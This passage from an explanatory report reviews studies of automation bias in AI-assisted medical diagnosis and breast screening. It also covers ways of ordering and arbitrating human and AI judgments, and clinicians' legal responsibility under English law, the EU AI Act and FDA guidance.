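Some overlap between a physician's answers and GPT-4's is natural when both are right. To estimate how much, the researchers compared physicians' answers with lists GPT-4 had written for the same cases without seeing them. All three diagnoses matched in 3% of 29 comparisons. For next steps, the lists matched completely 52% of the time when GPT-4 had seen the physician's answers and 24% when it hadn't.

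The sample covers only two of the six written cases, and the 3% is a single comparison, but the gap is too large to ignore. GPT-4 listed five diagnoses, so it could repeat the physician's three and still add two useful ones. But a physician who sees GPT-4 repeat a wrong diagnosis may take it as confirmation. Nearly all the physicians in both groups said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses.

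A hospital can send the case to the AI system without the clinician's answer, save the result, and only then compare the two. This takes clinicians almost no extra time and keeps the answers separate, so the hospital doesn't need to rely on a newer model that might follow the instruction better.

### What wrong advice costs

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested whether training protects doctors from bad advice. In mid-2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to look at recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% looked, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the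 recommendations for three of the cases.

The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 18 points.

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was twice the average, about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis.

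The trial shows that training didn't make the physicians immune to flawed advice, but it can't show whether training helped, since everyone had taken the course. It also can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none, because both groups had AI recommendations. Good models are wrong much less than half the time on cases like these, so the average loss in practice would be smaller.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from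 82% to 46%.

Wrong advice can do harm even when AI improves the overall results. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight French pathologists read 115 slides of throat biopsies with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. The slides ranged from healthy tissue to invasive cancer. Each pathologist read 39 slides with cancer, and together they missed about 54 of 312 cancers without AI and 35 with it.

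In 19 of the 35 misses, the AI system had also missed the cancer. These 19 were concentrated in six slides, several of which had crushed or badly angled tissue. The paper calls the errors AI-induced, but that seems too strong for most of them. The same pathologist had recognised the cancer without AI in only five of these readings, on four of the slides. The others may have been difficult for everyone. The clustering is still useful, because a hospital could route slides with these features to a specialist.

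### Committing to an answer first

If seeing the AI's answer can mislead people, an obvious remedy is to make them commit to their own answer first. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, the pet healthcare company. Each checked 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's predictions along with each X-ray, and the other eight saw them only after giving a provisional answer.

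Having radiologists answer before they saw the AI's output reduced their agreement with it from 91% to 89%. The difference looks small partly because most findings were absent in most dogs, which made agreement easy. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists reported it 71% of the time if they saw the flag immediately and 65% if they answered first.

The reduction happened whether the AI was right or wrong. On the findings with the clearest definitions, the results were:

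| | Saw AI immediately | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The losses and gains nearly cancelled out, leaving overall accuracy at 91% for those who saw the AI's predictions immediately and 90% for those who answered first. The AI alone scored 94%. With so few participants, the study could not have detected a small difference in accuracy.

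The radiologists who answered first hardly used the AI, changing only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Those changes were about 5% of the cases where they had initially disagreed with it. They also found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first protected their independence, but also seems to have anchored them to their own answers.

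Two results make the choice less stark. Answering first didn't noticeably slow the radiologists, who took a median of 152 seconds per X-ray compared with 139. And for findings that needed urgent care, the order hardly affected how often they followed the AI's flags (67% and 65%), perhaps because they looked at these findings more carefully anyway.

A larger study of skin disease also found that order had little effect on final accuracy. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians on 12 images each. Some answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and some after. Everyone then answered again, with the suggestion now visible to the first group and hidden from the second. Final accuracy differed between the groups by half a percentage point for the public and two points for the physicians,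 and neither difference was significant.

However, more people seemed to depend on the AI when it went first. Xu and colleagues counted participants who were right only on images that the AI also got right. When the AI went first, their share was about 8 percentage points higher among the public, though this difference was not statistically significant, and 19 points higher among physicians who were shown a language model's written explanations. The measure is crude because each person saw only two or three wrong suggestions.

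### What appears on the screen

The way a screen presents a prediction can change its effect. In the veterinary study, radiologists could see the AI's confidence in every finding, and a red triangle marked any finding at 60% or above. A finding at 59% is almost as likely as one at 61%, so the triangle should have made little difference. But when the AI's predictions appeared immediately, radiologists reported 20% of the findings with confidence just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it. Among radiologists who answered before seeing the predictions, the shares were 25% and 40%. The triangle therefore swayed radiologists even though they could see the exact confidence.

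Showing a confidence score doesn't guarantee anyone will use it. All six throat slides that both the AI and the pathologists missed carried a "low confidence" label. The less experienced pathologists followed some of these predictions anyway, including ones that described invasive cancer as healthy or only slightly abnormal tissue. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up warning for low-confidence predictions. Another option is to hide these predictions until the pathologist has answered.

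Explanations can make things worse as well as better. Xu and colleagues compared four displays. One showed only the prediction and the AI's confidence, and the others added a heat map of the important areas, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V. Members of the public had to tell harmless moles from melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The table gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's suggestion:

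| Display | When AI was right | When AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. They still gave the largest average gain, because the AI was right on ten of the 12 images:

(10/12 × 13.4) − (2/12 × 21.1) = 7.7 points

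By the same calculation, showing only the prediction and confidence gives a gain of 4.7 points. At these rates, adding a written explanation is better on average if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. But the explanation also makes each mistake harder to catch. GPT-4V wrote its explanations to fit predictions that another model had already made. When that model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V pointed out that the two halves of the mole didn't match, which sounds like a good reason for concern.

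The physicians had a harder task, naming the disease from a photograph. Written explanations helped them least, although the differences were not significant. Wrong suggestions hardly lowered their accuracy. Xu and colleagues suggest that expertise makes people resilient, which may be true, but the physicians had named only 11.5% of the diseases correctly without AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

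The AI's omissions also affect people. In the eye-tracking study of ten mammogram readers, sensitivity fell sharply on cancers that the AI had missed. But AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that specificity on healthy scans with false marks rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. On one healthy scan, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did when they saw marks with suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. The low scores may have reassured them, though practice may have helped too, because everyone read without AI first. Readings also took longer when there were more marks, with a median of 25 seconds for no marks and 34 seconds for four or more.

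### Telling the second reader who read first

In most double reading, the second radiologist works independently. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the second reader sees the first reader's marks. Four radiologists each acted as second reader for mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was an AI system for a random half of the cases and one of five other radiologists for the rest. In half of the cases, the second readers knew whether the first reader was the AI system or a radiologist.

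The odds that the second reader would correct the first reader's mistake were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI system. This is the opposite of automation bias. The difference came mostly from dismissing false alarms, which a radiologist can do by looking closely at the marked spot. A plausible but wrong paragraph of diagnostic reasoning, like those in the Pakistani trial, may be harder to check.

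Despite the greater scrutiny it received, putting the AI system first led to lower final accuracy (80.8%) than putting a radiologist first (85.0%), because the AI raised many more false alarms and the second readers removed only some of them. They dismissed 63% of its marks on large harmless calcium deposits but just 21% of those on harmless masses.

Second readers were also better at removing incorrect marks than at finding cancers the first reader had missed. Across human and AI first readers, they corrected 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. If a second reading is mainly meant to find missed cancers, showing the first reader's marks may defeat that purpose.

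Telling second readers who had done the first reading raised the share of mistakes they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. All of them had seen a summary of the AI system's accuracy and common errors, so when they knew the source, they knew what to look for. The label "AI" might not help someone much if they know nothing about the system. Disclosing the source takes little effort, however, and this experiment gives no reason to conceal it.

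### An AI system that interrupts only when needed

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has tested the alerts-only arrangement on a large scale. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and often work without a doctor to consult. In early 2024, Penda gave them a language model that reviewed a visit when they clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the officers used it in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on good advice.

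Penda then rebuilt the tool, AI Consult, to run in the background. Each time a clinical officer finishes part of the record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or prescription, GPT-4o checks what they have written so far. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinical officer can choose to read. A red alert opens a window that they must read and acknowledge before continuing, but they still make the decision.

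Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinical officer had usually explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. The alert threshold was also hard to set. Early versions gave red alerts whenever parts of the patient's history were missing, which was reasonable in principle but required more documentation than a busy clinic could manage. Penda relaxed that rule but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse.

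In a comparison of 39,849 visits, independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinical officers with AI Consult. During the study, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that the clinical officers learned to avoid some mistakes. These rates also show that an AI system that interrupts "only when needed" can still interrupt often. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

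*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later randomised trial, found no clear benefit for patients. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Because failures were so rare, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

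Expert reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with AI. However, they were judging the written record, and a tool that prompts people to write more can improve the record more than the care. The trial found no improvement in antibiotic prescribing or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure.

Reviewers judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, though clinical officers fully followed only 195 of them. The median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without AI. An alert may have made a large difference for some patients. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining a baby. She says she would have sent the child home if AI Consult had not prompted her, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

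A green tick on a wrong diagnosis could reassure a clinical officer who might otherwise have reconsidered it, so a clinic should also review a sample of visits without alerts.

The AI can also display suggestions throughout the visit. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested this with 13 Spanish family doctors in 260 simulated consultations. With a system built on GPT-4o, the doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 62% when they had neither AI nor reference materials. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the AI.

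When the system's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 39% of the time if it was hidden. Doctors and AI sometimes make the same mistake independently, so at most the 17-point difference reflects doctors adopting the AI's errors, and that difference was not statistically significant. Counting only how often doctors agreed with wrong suggestions would have greatly overstated automation bias.

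### When each order should prevail

The invented audit of 1,000 cases described earlier can show how the choice of who goes first depends on the AI system. The clinician made 95 errors. Only the model was right in 80 cases, and only the clinician was right in 60. Suppose clinicians who see the AI's answer first adopt 80% of its good corrections and 60% of its bad ones, while those who commit to their own answer first adopt 40% of the good and 10% of the bad.

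AI first: 95 − (0.8 × 80) + (0.6 × 60) = 67 errors

Person first: 95 − (0.4 × 80) + (0.1 × 60) = 69 errors

The totals are almost the same, as in the real experiments, but AI first leads the clinician into 36 new errors and person first into only six. The other two rows show a better model and one that has deteriorated, perhaps after a change of scanner:

| Model | Only AI right | Only clinician right | Errors, AI first | Errors, person first |
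|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 60 | 67 | 69 |
| Better | 85 | 30 | 45 | 64 |
| Deteriorated | 50 | 120 | 127 | 87 |

With the better model, having clinicians make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer leads to 19 more errors than showing them the answer first. With the deteriorated model, showing the AI's answer first is much worse than using no AI, while having clinicians judge first still helps a little. At these rates of adoption, showing the AI's answer first leads to fewer errors when the cases that only the AI gets right outnumber those that only the clinician gets right by more than 1.25 to 1.

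A missed cancer harms the patient equally whether the AI or the doctor made the mistake. So AI should go first when a hospital has shown, on its own recent cases, that the AI is clearly better, and when mistakes would soon be discovered. The argument is even stronger when delay is dangerous. An emergency doctor with little information may benefit most from seeing a list of possible diagnoses early, while there is time to ask about them.

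A person should judge the case before seeing the AI's answer when the hospital doesn't yet know how the AI system performs on its patients, or when a mistake could stay hidden for years, as in cancer screening. The same applies when the person's reading is supposed to count as an independent second opinion. Inexperienced readers also have reason to answer first, because they are the most likely to follow wrong advice and still need the practice. If the AI also produces its answer without seeing the person's, the hospital can compare two independent readings.

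Alerts suit routine work in which a clinician sees many patients and most decisions are sound. They preserve the clinician's first judgment and take little time, if most interruptions are worth reading.

Answering first adds less time than one might expect. The veterinary radiologists took about as long either way, and the physicians in Everett and colleagues' study needed at most about a minute and a half more per case. The first answer can also be short. A doctor can record just the leading diagnosis and whether the patient can safely wait, then look at what the AI system found.

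## Resolving disagreements between a person and an AI system

If a hospital keeps the person's answer separate from the AI system's, the two will often conflict. The hospital can act if either of them flags a case, act only if both do, or ask for a third judgment.

### Three rules

If the hospital acts when either the person or the AI system flags a patient, it misses only the patients both miss, but it gets the false alarms of both. If it acts only when both flag a patient, it gets only the false alarms they share, but it misses every patient whom either one misses.

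Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, give enough detail to compare the rules on the same women. At six German sites, two radiologists and the AI system Transpara independently read the mammograms of 15,356 women. A consensus meeting, which could see the AI's output, then discussed every scan that any of them had flagged. For one average radiologist paired with the AI, the results would have been roughly:

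| Rule | Women recalled | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist decides alone | 887 | 88 | 799 |
| Either flags | 1,848 | 110 | 1,738 |
| Both flag | 262 | 80 | 182 |
| Meeting decides if either flags | 704 | 110 | 594 |

Recalling every woman flagged by either the person or the AI system would find 30 more cancers than recalling only those flagged by both, but it would also recall 52 more healthy women for each extra cancer found. With the meeting to resolve disagreements, that number falls to about 14.

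Requiring both the person and the AI to flag a case could also miss some of the most dangerous cancers. The AI missed 13 cancers, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. The rule makes more sense when a false alarm does serious harm and a missed patient will soon have another test.

Recalling every woman flagged by either the reader or the AI can overwhelm a clinic. In a simulation from Munich that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, this rule raised the share of women recalled from 13.4% to as much as 25.5% and found no more cancers than double reading. The Munich centre already recalled unusually many women, so the numbers would be lower elsewhere. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, describe a British unit where human readers disagreed about 815 women in two years. Without a consensus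 meeting, the unit would have had to recall all of them. The meeting recalled 312, of whom 40 had cancer.

The third judgment could also come from software. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* applied an AI system to mammograms from 2011 to 2013 that radiologists had decided to recall. The system would have prevented 30% of the false recalls but lowered the share of cancers found from 96.7% to 91.1%.

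In the German table, the meeting removes two thirds of the false alarms. The table shows no lost cancers, but it leaves out any that the meeting dismissed, because Lehnen and colleagues counted only cancers that doctors diagnosed after a recall. Finding the dismissed ones takes years of follow-up.

### The NHS arbitration study

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had that follow-up in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They took mammograms of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, mostly from 2016, and analysed 45,602 of them after exclusions. They counted any cancer diagnosed within 39 months, long enough to include the next routine NHS screening. Of the 723 women with cancer, 352 were diagnosed from the original screening, 136 had interval cancers, and 235 had *next-round cancers*, which doctors found at the next screening.

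The study compared two arrangements on these women. One used the recall decisions of the two original human readers. The other kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader with an AI system from Google. One centre sends only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sends every case that either reader flags. The two arrangements together produced 8,732 arbitrations.

Twenty-two NHS readers, only one of whom had used AI before, arbitrated these cases in pairs. Each pair looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one, then at the first two opinions, including the AI's marks. The table shows the share of cancers flagged by at least one of the first two readers, and the share that the pairs then recalled:

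| | Two people: before | Two people: after | Person and AI: before | Person and AI: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the person and the AI had flagged 124 of the 371 women with interval or next-round cancers, while two people had flagged 51. After arbitration, those numbers fell to 31 and 21. Many cancers could have been found up to three years earlier with the AI, and arbitration removed most of that chance. But it also spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall, which raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%.

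Overall sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without. Both figures are low because half of the cancers were found only later. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to five percentage points, and the AI arrangement easily met that standard. The difference amounts to nine women and could be due to chance.

The first row of the table shows that arbitrators also wrongly dismiss cancers when no AI is involved. Two human readers score 100% before arbitration by definition, because these are the cancers that the original readers and arbitrators found. When new pairs arbitrated the same human opinions, they dismissed 26 of the 352 cancers. The new arbitrators may have been less careful because no patient depended on them, or the outcome of a borderline case may depend on who arbitrates.

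### Why the overrulings were not all plain mistakes

Arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. Thirteen of these cancers had been found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. Google's own account of the study, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), describes these decisions as mistakes and calls for more work on trust and on explaining the AI's results.

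That is only partly fair to the arbitrators. Experts knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women:

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other spot | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Not the cancer | 36 |

In the last group, the arbitrators were right that the marked spot was harmless. A recall might still have helped these women, but the clinic would have first tested the wrong place. Arbitration failed most clearly for the 24 women in the first row.

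The arbitrators also had good reason to doubt the AI. It flagged 3,124 healthy women, and the arbitrators correctly overruled it on 2,307 of them. They overruled it 2,400 times in all, so 96% of those decisions were right. Accepting those 2,400 flags would have meant recalling 25 healthy women for each woman with cancer. Among the women the arbitrators did recall, the ratio was about four to one.

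Earlier images often swayed the readers. About three quarters of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram available, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arrangement. The readers said that the earlier mammogram changed their decision in 66% or 71% of these women's cases (the paper gives both figures), compared with 60% of all arbitrated cases that had one. A spot that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless, and the arbitrators knew that the AI could not compare new images with earlier ones. But a slow-growing cancer can also seem unchanged.

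Some distrust of AI may have contributed too. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that consensus meetings in the ScreenTrustCAD trial recalled 14.2% of women flagged by one radiologist alone, but 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist. For every 1,000 women flagged, that is about ten cancers from 46 recalls for the AI and about five from 142 recalls for the radiologist.

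The people at the meetings seem to have required stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag. However, the trial's researchers note that the AI may flag signs that are less obvious to radiologists. If only the most obvious cases were recalled, a high cancer rate among them doesn't show that the dismissed women had cancer as well. In the London data, about 4% of the women whose AI flags the arbitrators dismissed had cancer or developed it within 39 months.

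### Telling an early cancer from a false alarm

Among the London women for whom arbitrators overruled the AI, the odds of cancer were about 1 to 25. Suppose a programme wants to recall women whose chance of cancer is at least 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. To justify recalling a woman from the London group, the arbitrator would need another sign that is about 2.8 times as common in early cancers as in false alarms.

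One obvious thing to check is how the marked spot looks. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) compared 120 Norwegian mammograms from women without cancer with 120 from women with it. Two AI systems had given all of them very high scores. Calcium deposits alone accounted for about 70% of the marks in healthy women but only 25% of the cancers. Masses with spiky edges accounted for 29% of the cancers and none of the marks in healthy women.

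Early cancers may not have these features yet. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, looked back at 61 cancers that at least one of the two systems had scored highly both four and two years before diagnosis. None had a spiky mass on either earlier scan. Four years before diagnosis, 73% had no visible feature where the cancer later appeared.

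The two AI systems marked the right place in 61% and 57% of the cancers they had scored highly four years ahead. Two radiologists reviewed these correctly marked scans, knowing where the cancer would appear, and still judged that 89% showed nothing or only non-specific signs. In those cases, an arbitrator couldn't confirm the AI's flag by examining the same image more closely.

More information about the flag might help arbitrators judge it. The London arbitrators saw boxes around suspicious areas but no scores, so they couldn't tell a strong suspicion from a weak one. They might also give more weight to a mark that appears in both views of the breast or returns at the next screening. For one of the Norwegian systems, the share of cancers correctly marked in both views rose from 42% four years before diagnosis to 61% two years before. But that study included only women who developed cancer,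 so it can't show how often false alarms follow the same pattern.

*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that estimates how reliable its own mammogram readings are. The system detected 93% of cancers, and 94.6% of its negative results were correct. In ordinary screening, more than 99% of negative results are correct, so cancer must have been far more common in the test cases than it is there. An arbitrator would need to know how well the reliability estimate works on disputed flags.

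The value of earlier mammograms as evidence is harder to judge. In the Norwegian comparison, radiologists rated 93% of the AI's false alarms as normal when they had an earlier scan and 58% when they didn't. Earlier scans help people dismiss false alarms, but the London results suggest they may also lead people to dismiss cancers. A fair test of earlier scans would include both false alarms and cancers.

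### What arbitration adds to the workload

Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of human screening reads in the women analysed. The reduction was 46% when counting women whose scans the AI couldn't process, such as those with implants. Arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283.

The increase was 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every flag. Part of the reason may be that human second readers often know the first reader's opinion, and so may disagree with it less often than an AI system that doesn't see it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study, found that second readers knew the first reader's opinion at four of five NHS services.

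Warren and colleagues estimate that AI would save 36% of reading time at one centre and 44% at the other, if an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary reads. These percentages seem to compare the time saved with the time for the initial reads alone. With arbitration included in both totals, measured in ordinary reads, the calculation is:

Two people: 91,204 + (5 × 3,449) = 108,449

Person and AI: 45,602 + (5 × 5,283) = 72,017

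This is still a large saving, at 34%. An arbitration would have to take as long as 25 ordinary reads to cancel it. A centre could still struggle if only a few senior staff can arbitrate, because they would have to do all the extra work.

The AI's threshold strongly affects how many cases need arbitration. In an Australian simulation reviewed by Sossavi and colleagues, replacing a reader with AI raised arbitrations by 305% at one threshold and 113% at a stricter one. A stricter threshold may miss few additional cancers. De Vries and colleagues calculated that in GEMINI it would have cut the extra reviews by a third and missed one of 11 cancers. In ScreenTrustCAD, replacing one radiologist would add only 1,562 consensus discussions per 100,000 women, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2023).

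### Remedies for wrongly dismissed flags

The arbitrator's job would be easier if the AI marked the location of cancers more accurately. Among the 84 women with a known cancer location, this could help the 36 whose cancer the AI had not marked and perhaps the 20 with distracting extra marks. But arbitrators dismissed another 24 cancers that the AI had marked perfectly, so more accurate marks would not be enough. Warren and colleagues also suggest that the AI should use earlier mammograms and show what kind of abnormality it has found and how confident it is.

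Another option is to ask a clinician who has seen neither answer. This would remove any bias against AI flags, and it would help most when the cancer is visible but arbitrators discount the flag because it came from the AI. It would help much less with early cancers. The two original readers together flagged only 51 of the 371 interval and next-round cancers, so a third person looking at the same images would probably miss most of the others too. If the programme took a majority vote, the two people would usually outvote the AI. It would be easier to have arbitrators record their own view before they see the first two opinions, since the London pairs already looked at the images first.

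An extra scan can provide evidence that the mammogram doesn't contain. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on the ScreenTrustMRI trial, which offered MRI to women with clear mammograms whom an AI system had classified as high-risk. Those who had MRI had less than one-fifth the rate of "early detection failure". This is the most direct support for any of the remedies, although the trial selected women by predicted risk rather than because arbitrators had overruled a flag.

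Giving MRI to all 2,400 London women on whom arbitrators overruled the AI would be difficult, because it would mean scanning about 5% of everyone screened and about 26 women for each one with cancer. A programme could limit MRI to women with the highest scores, or with marks that appear in both views, but it would first need to check how many cancers this would miss.

Early repeat testing costs less per woman, gives a cancer time to become visible, and fits the evidence that dismissed women have a higher risk. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* found that in Norway, where two people read each scan, women dismissed at a consensus meeting were more likely to develop cancer later than women cleared by both readers. Subelack and colleagues found that in 26% of interval cancers, Swiss radiologists had noticed something at the previous screening.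 The radiologists had investigated about half of those women further without finding cancer, so even an immediate recall isn't always enough.

If the London centres repeated the mammogram after one year instead of three, they might find some of the 52 next-round cancers whose AI flags were overruled up to two years sooner. But a repeat that early could miss others, because in the Norwegian study of early marks, 47% of the cancers still had no visible feature two years before diagnosis. None of these studies tested early repeats after an overruled AI flag, so a programme would have to run its own trial and count the harm from worry and from treating cancers that would never have caused trouble.

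A programme can also change the default for cases where the arbitrators are unsure. In MASAI, radiologists were to recall women in the top 1% of AI scores unless the flag was an obvious false alarm, as Sossavi and colleagues note. This rule puts the burden of proof on a radiologist who wants to dismiss the flag, but only where the AI is most likely to be right.

Feedback is the cheapest remedy but also the slowest, because an arbitrator who dismisses an early cancer may not learn of it for three years, if ever. Warren and colleagues suggest showing readers the AI's predictions along with what happened to the patients. Arbitrators who saw only the 93 cancers might start accepting far too many flags, so they should also see a sample of the 2,307 healthy women they were right not to recall, and learn how common each outcome is.

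## Assigning responsibility for the final decision

When an arbitrator dismisses an AI flag and the woman turns out to have cancer, someone may have to answer for the decision. Hospitals often declare in advance that the clinician remains responsible. But the person liable for harm may not be the one who makes the decision in practice, or the one with the authority to change it.

Suppose a physician has eight hours to approve 240 prescription renewals recommended by an AI system, or two minutes for each. If it takes six minutes to read a patient's record and check the latest blood tests, the physician can properly check only 80. The physician must then sign the other 160 unchecked or leave those patients without their medicine. If the physician signs them, the AI system has in effect decided those 160, even though the physician has the authority to refuse all 240 and may be liable for any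 of them.

Even with more time, a physician may be unable to find an AI system's mistake if the system gives no reasons or leaves a crucial fact out of its summary. But Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* notes that the doctor who signs a prescription is normally legally responsible for any problems it causes.

### Following or rejecting a more accurate AI system

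A doctor can be wrong without being negligent. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains how English courts tell the difference. Under the 1957 case *Bolam*, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, but the 1997 case *Bolitho* lets a court reject that opinion if it is illogical. Courts hold doctors to the standard of an ordinary competent doctor in the same field, so inexperience is no excuse.

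According to Berz, doctors currently have no general duty to follow an AI system just because it is more accurate on average. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor on a particular patient. In the invented audit of 1,000 cases, the model was more accurate overall than the clinician, but the clinician was right in 60 (43%) of the 140 cases that only one of them got right. Lawsuits would come mainly from the other 80, where the clinician was wrong, so overruling the model would look more reckless than it was.

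Berz proposes that doctors should have to justify rejecting an AI recommendation only if the system is lawful, suitable for the patient, and endorsed by a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. The doctor would also have to be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the system made the recommendation. A good justification would be specific, such as evidence that the system works badly on similar patients, rather than general unease.

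Following the system isn't automatically safe either. Berz imagines a doctor who stops investigating because an AI tool has not flagged a brain tumour. Relying on an endorsed tool within its intended use would normally be reasonable, but it could be negligent if the tool had not been validated for the patient's group, or if the symptoms and other tests pointed to a tumour.

Requiring an explanation has a drawback. In the skin disease experiment by Xu and colleagues, written explanations also made people follow wrong suggestions more often. An explanation could therefore make a mistaken decision more likely and easier to defend in court. Berz accepts that such tools don't always improve judgment, but thinks it's unfair to hold doctors responsible for advice they can't question.

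Records can also decide a case, because courts may hold missing evidence against whoever had a duty to keep it. In one case Berz cites, an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements, so the court looked more favourably on the injured worker's evidence. A hospital should therefore record what the AI system recommended and why the clinician accepted or rejected it.

### Rules that require a person

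Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, override an output and stop the system. It doesn't require a person to approve every output of a medical system. It also doesn't settle who pays for harm, and the EU has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability.

Berz notes that the EU AI Act treats AI medical devices as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside assessment. The Act originally gave these devices until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that deadline to as late as August 2028. It also proposed postponing the deadline for other high-risk uses, such as emergency triage, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. On either timetable, the high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. Once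 they do, hospitals will have to monitor these systems and keep their automatic logs for at least six months.

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, though not software that analyses medical images. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept this condition in its January 2026 guidance. But it no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The exemption assumes that clinicians will review the reasons for a recommendation, but they may not have time to do so in an overloaded clinic.

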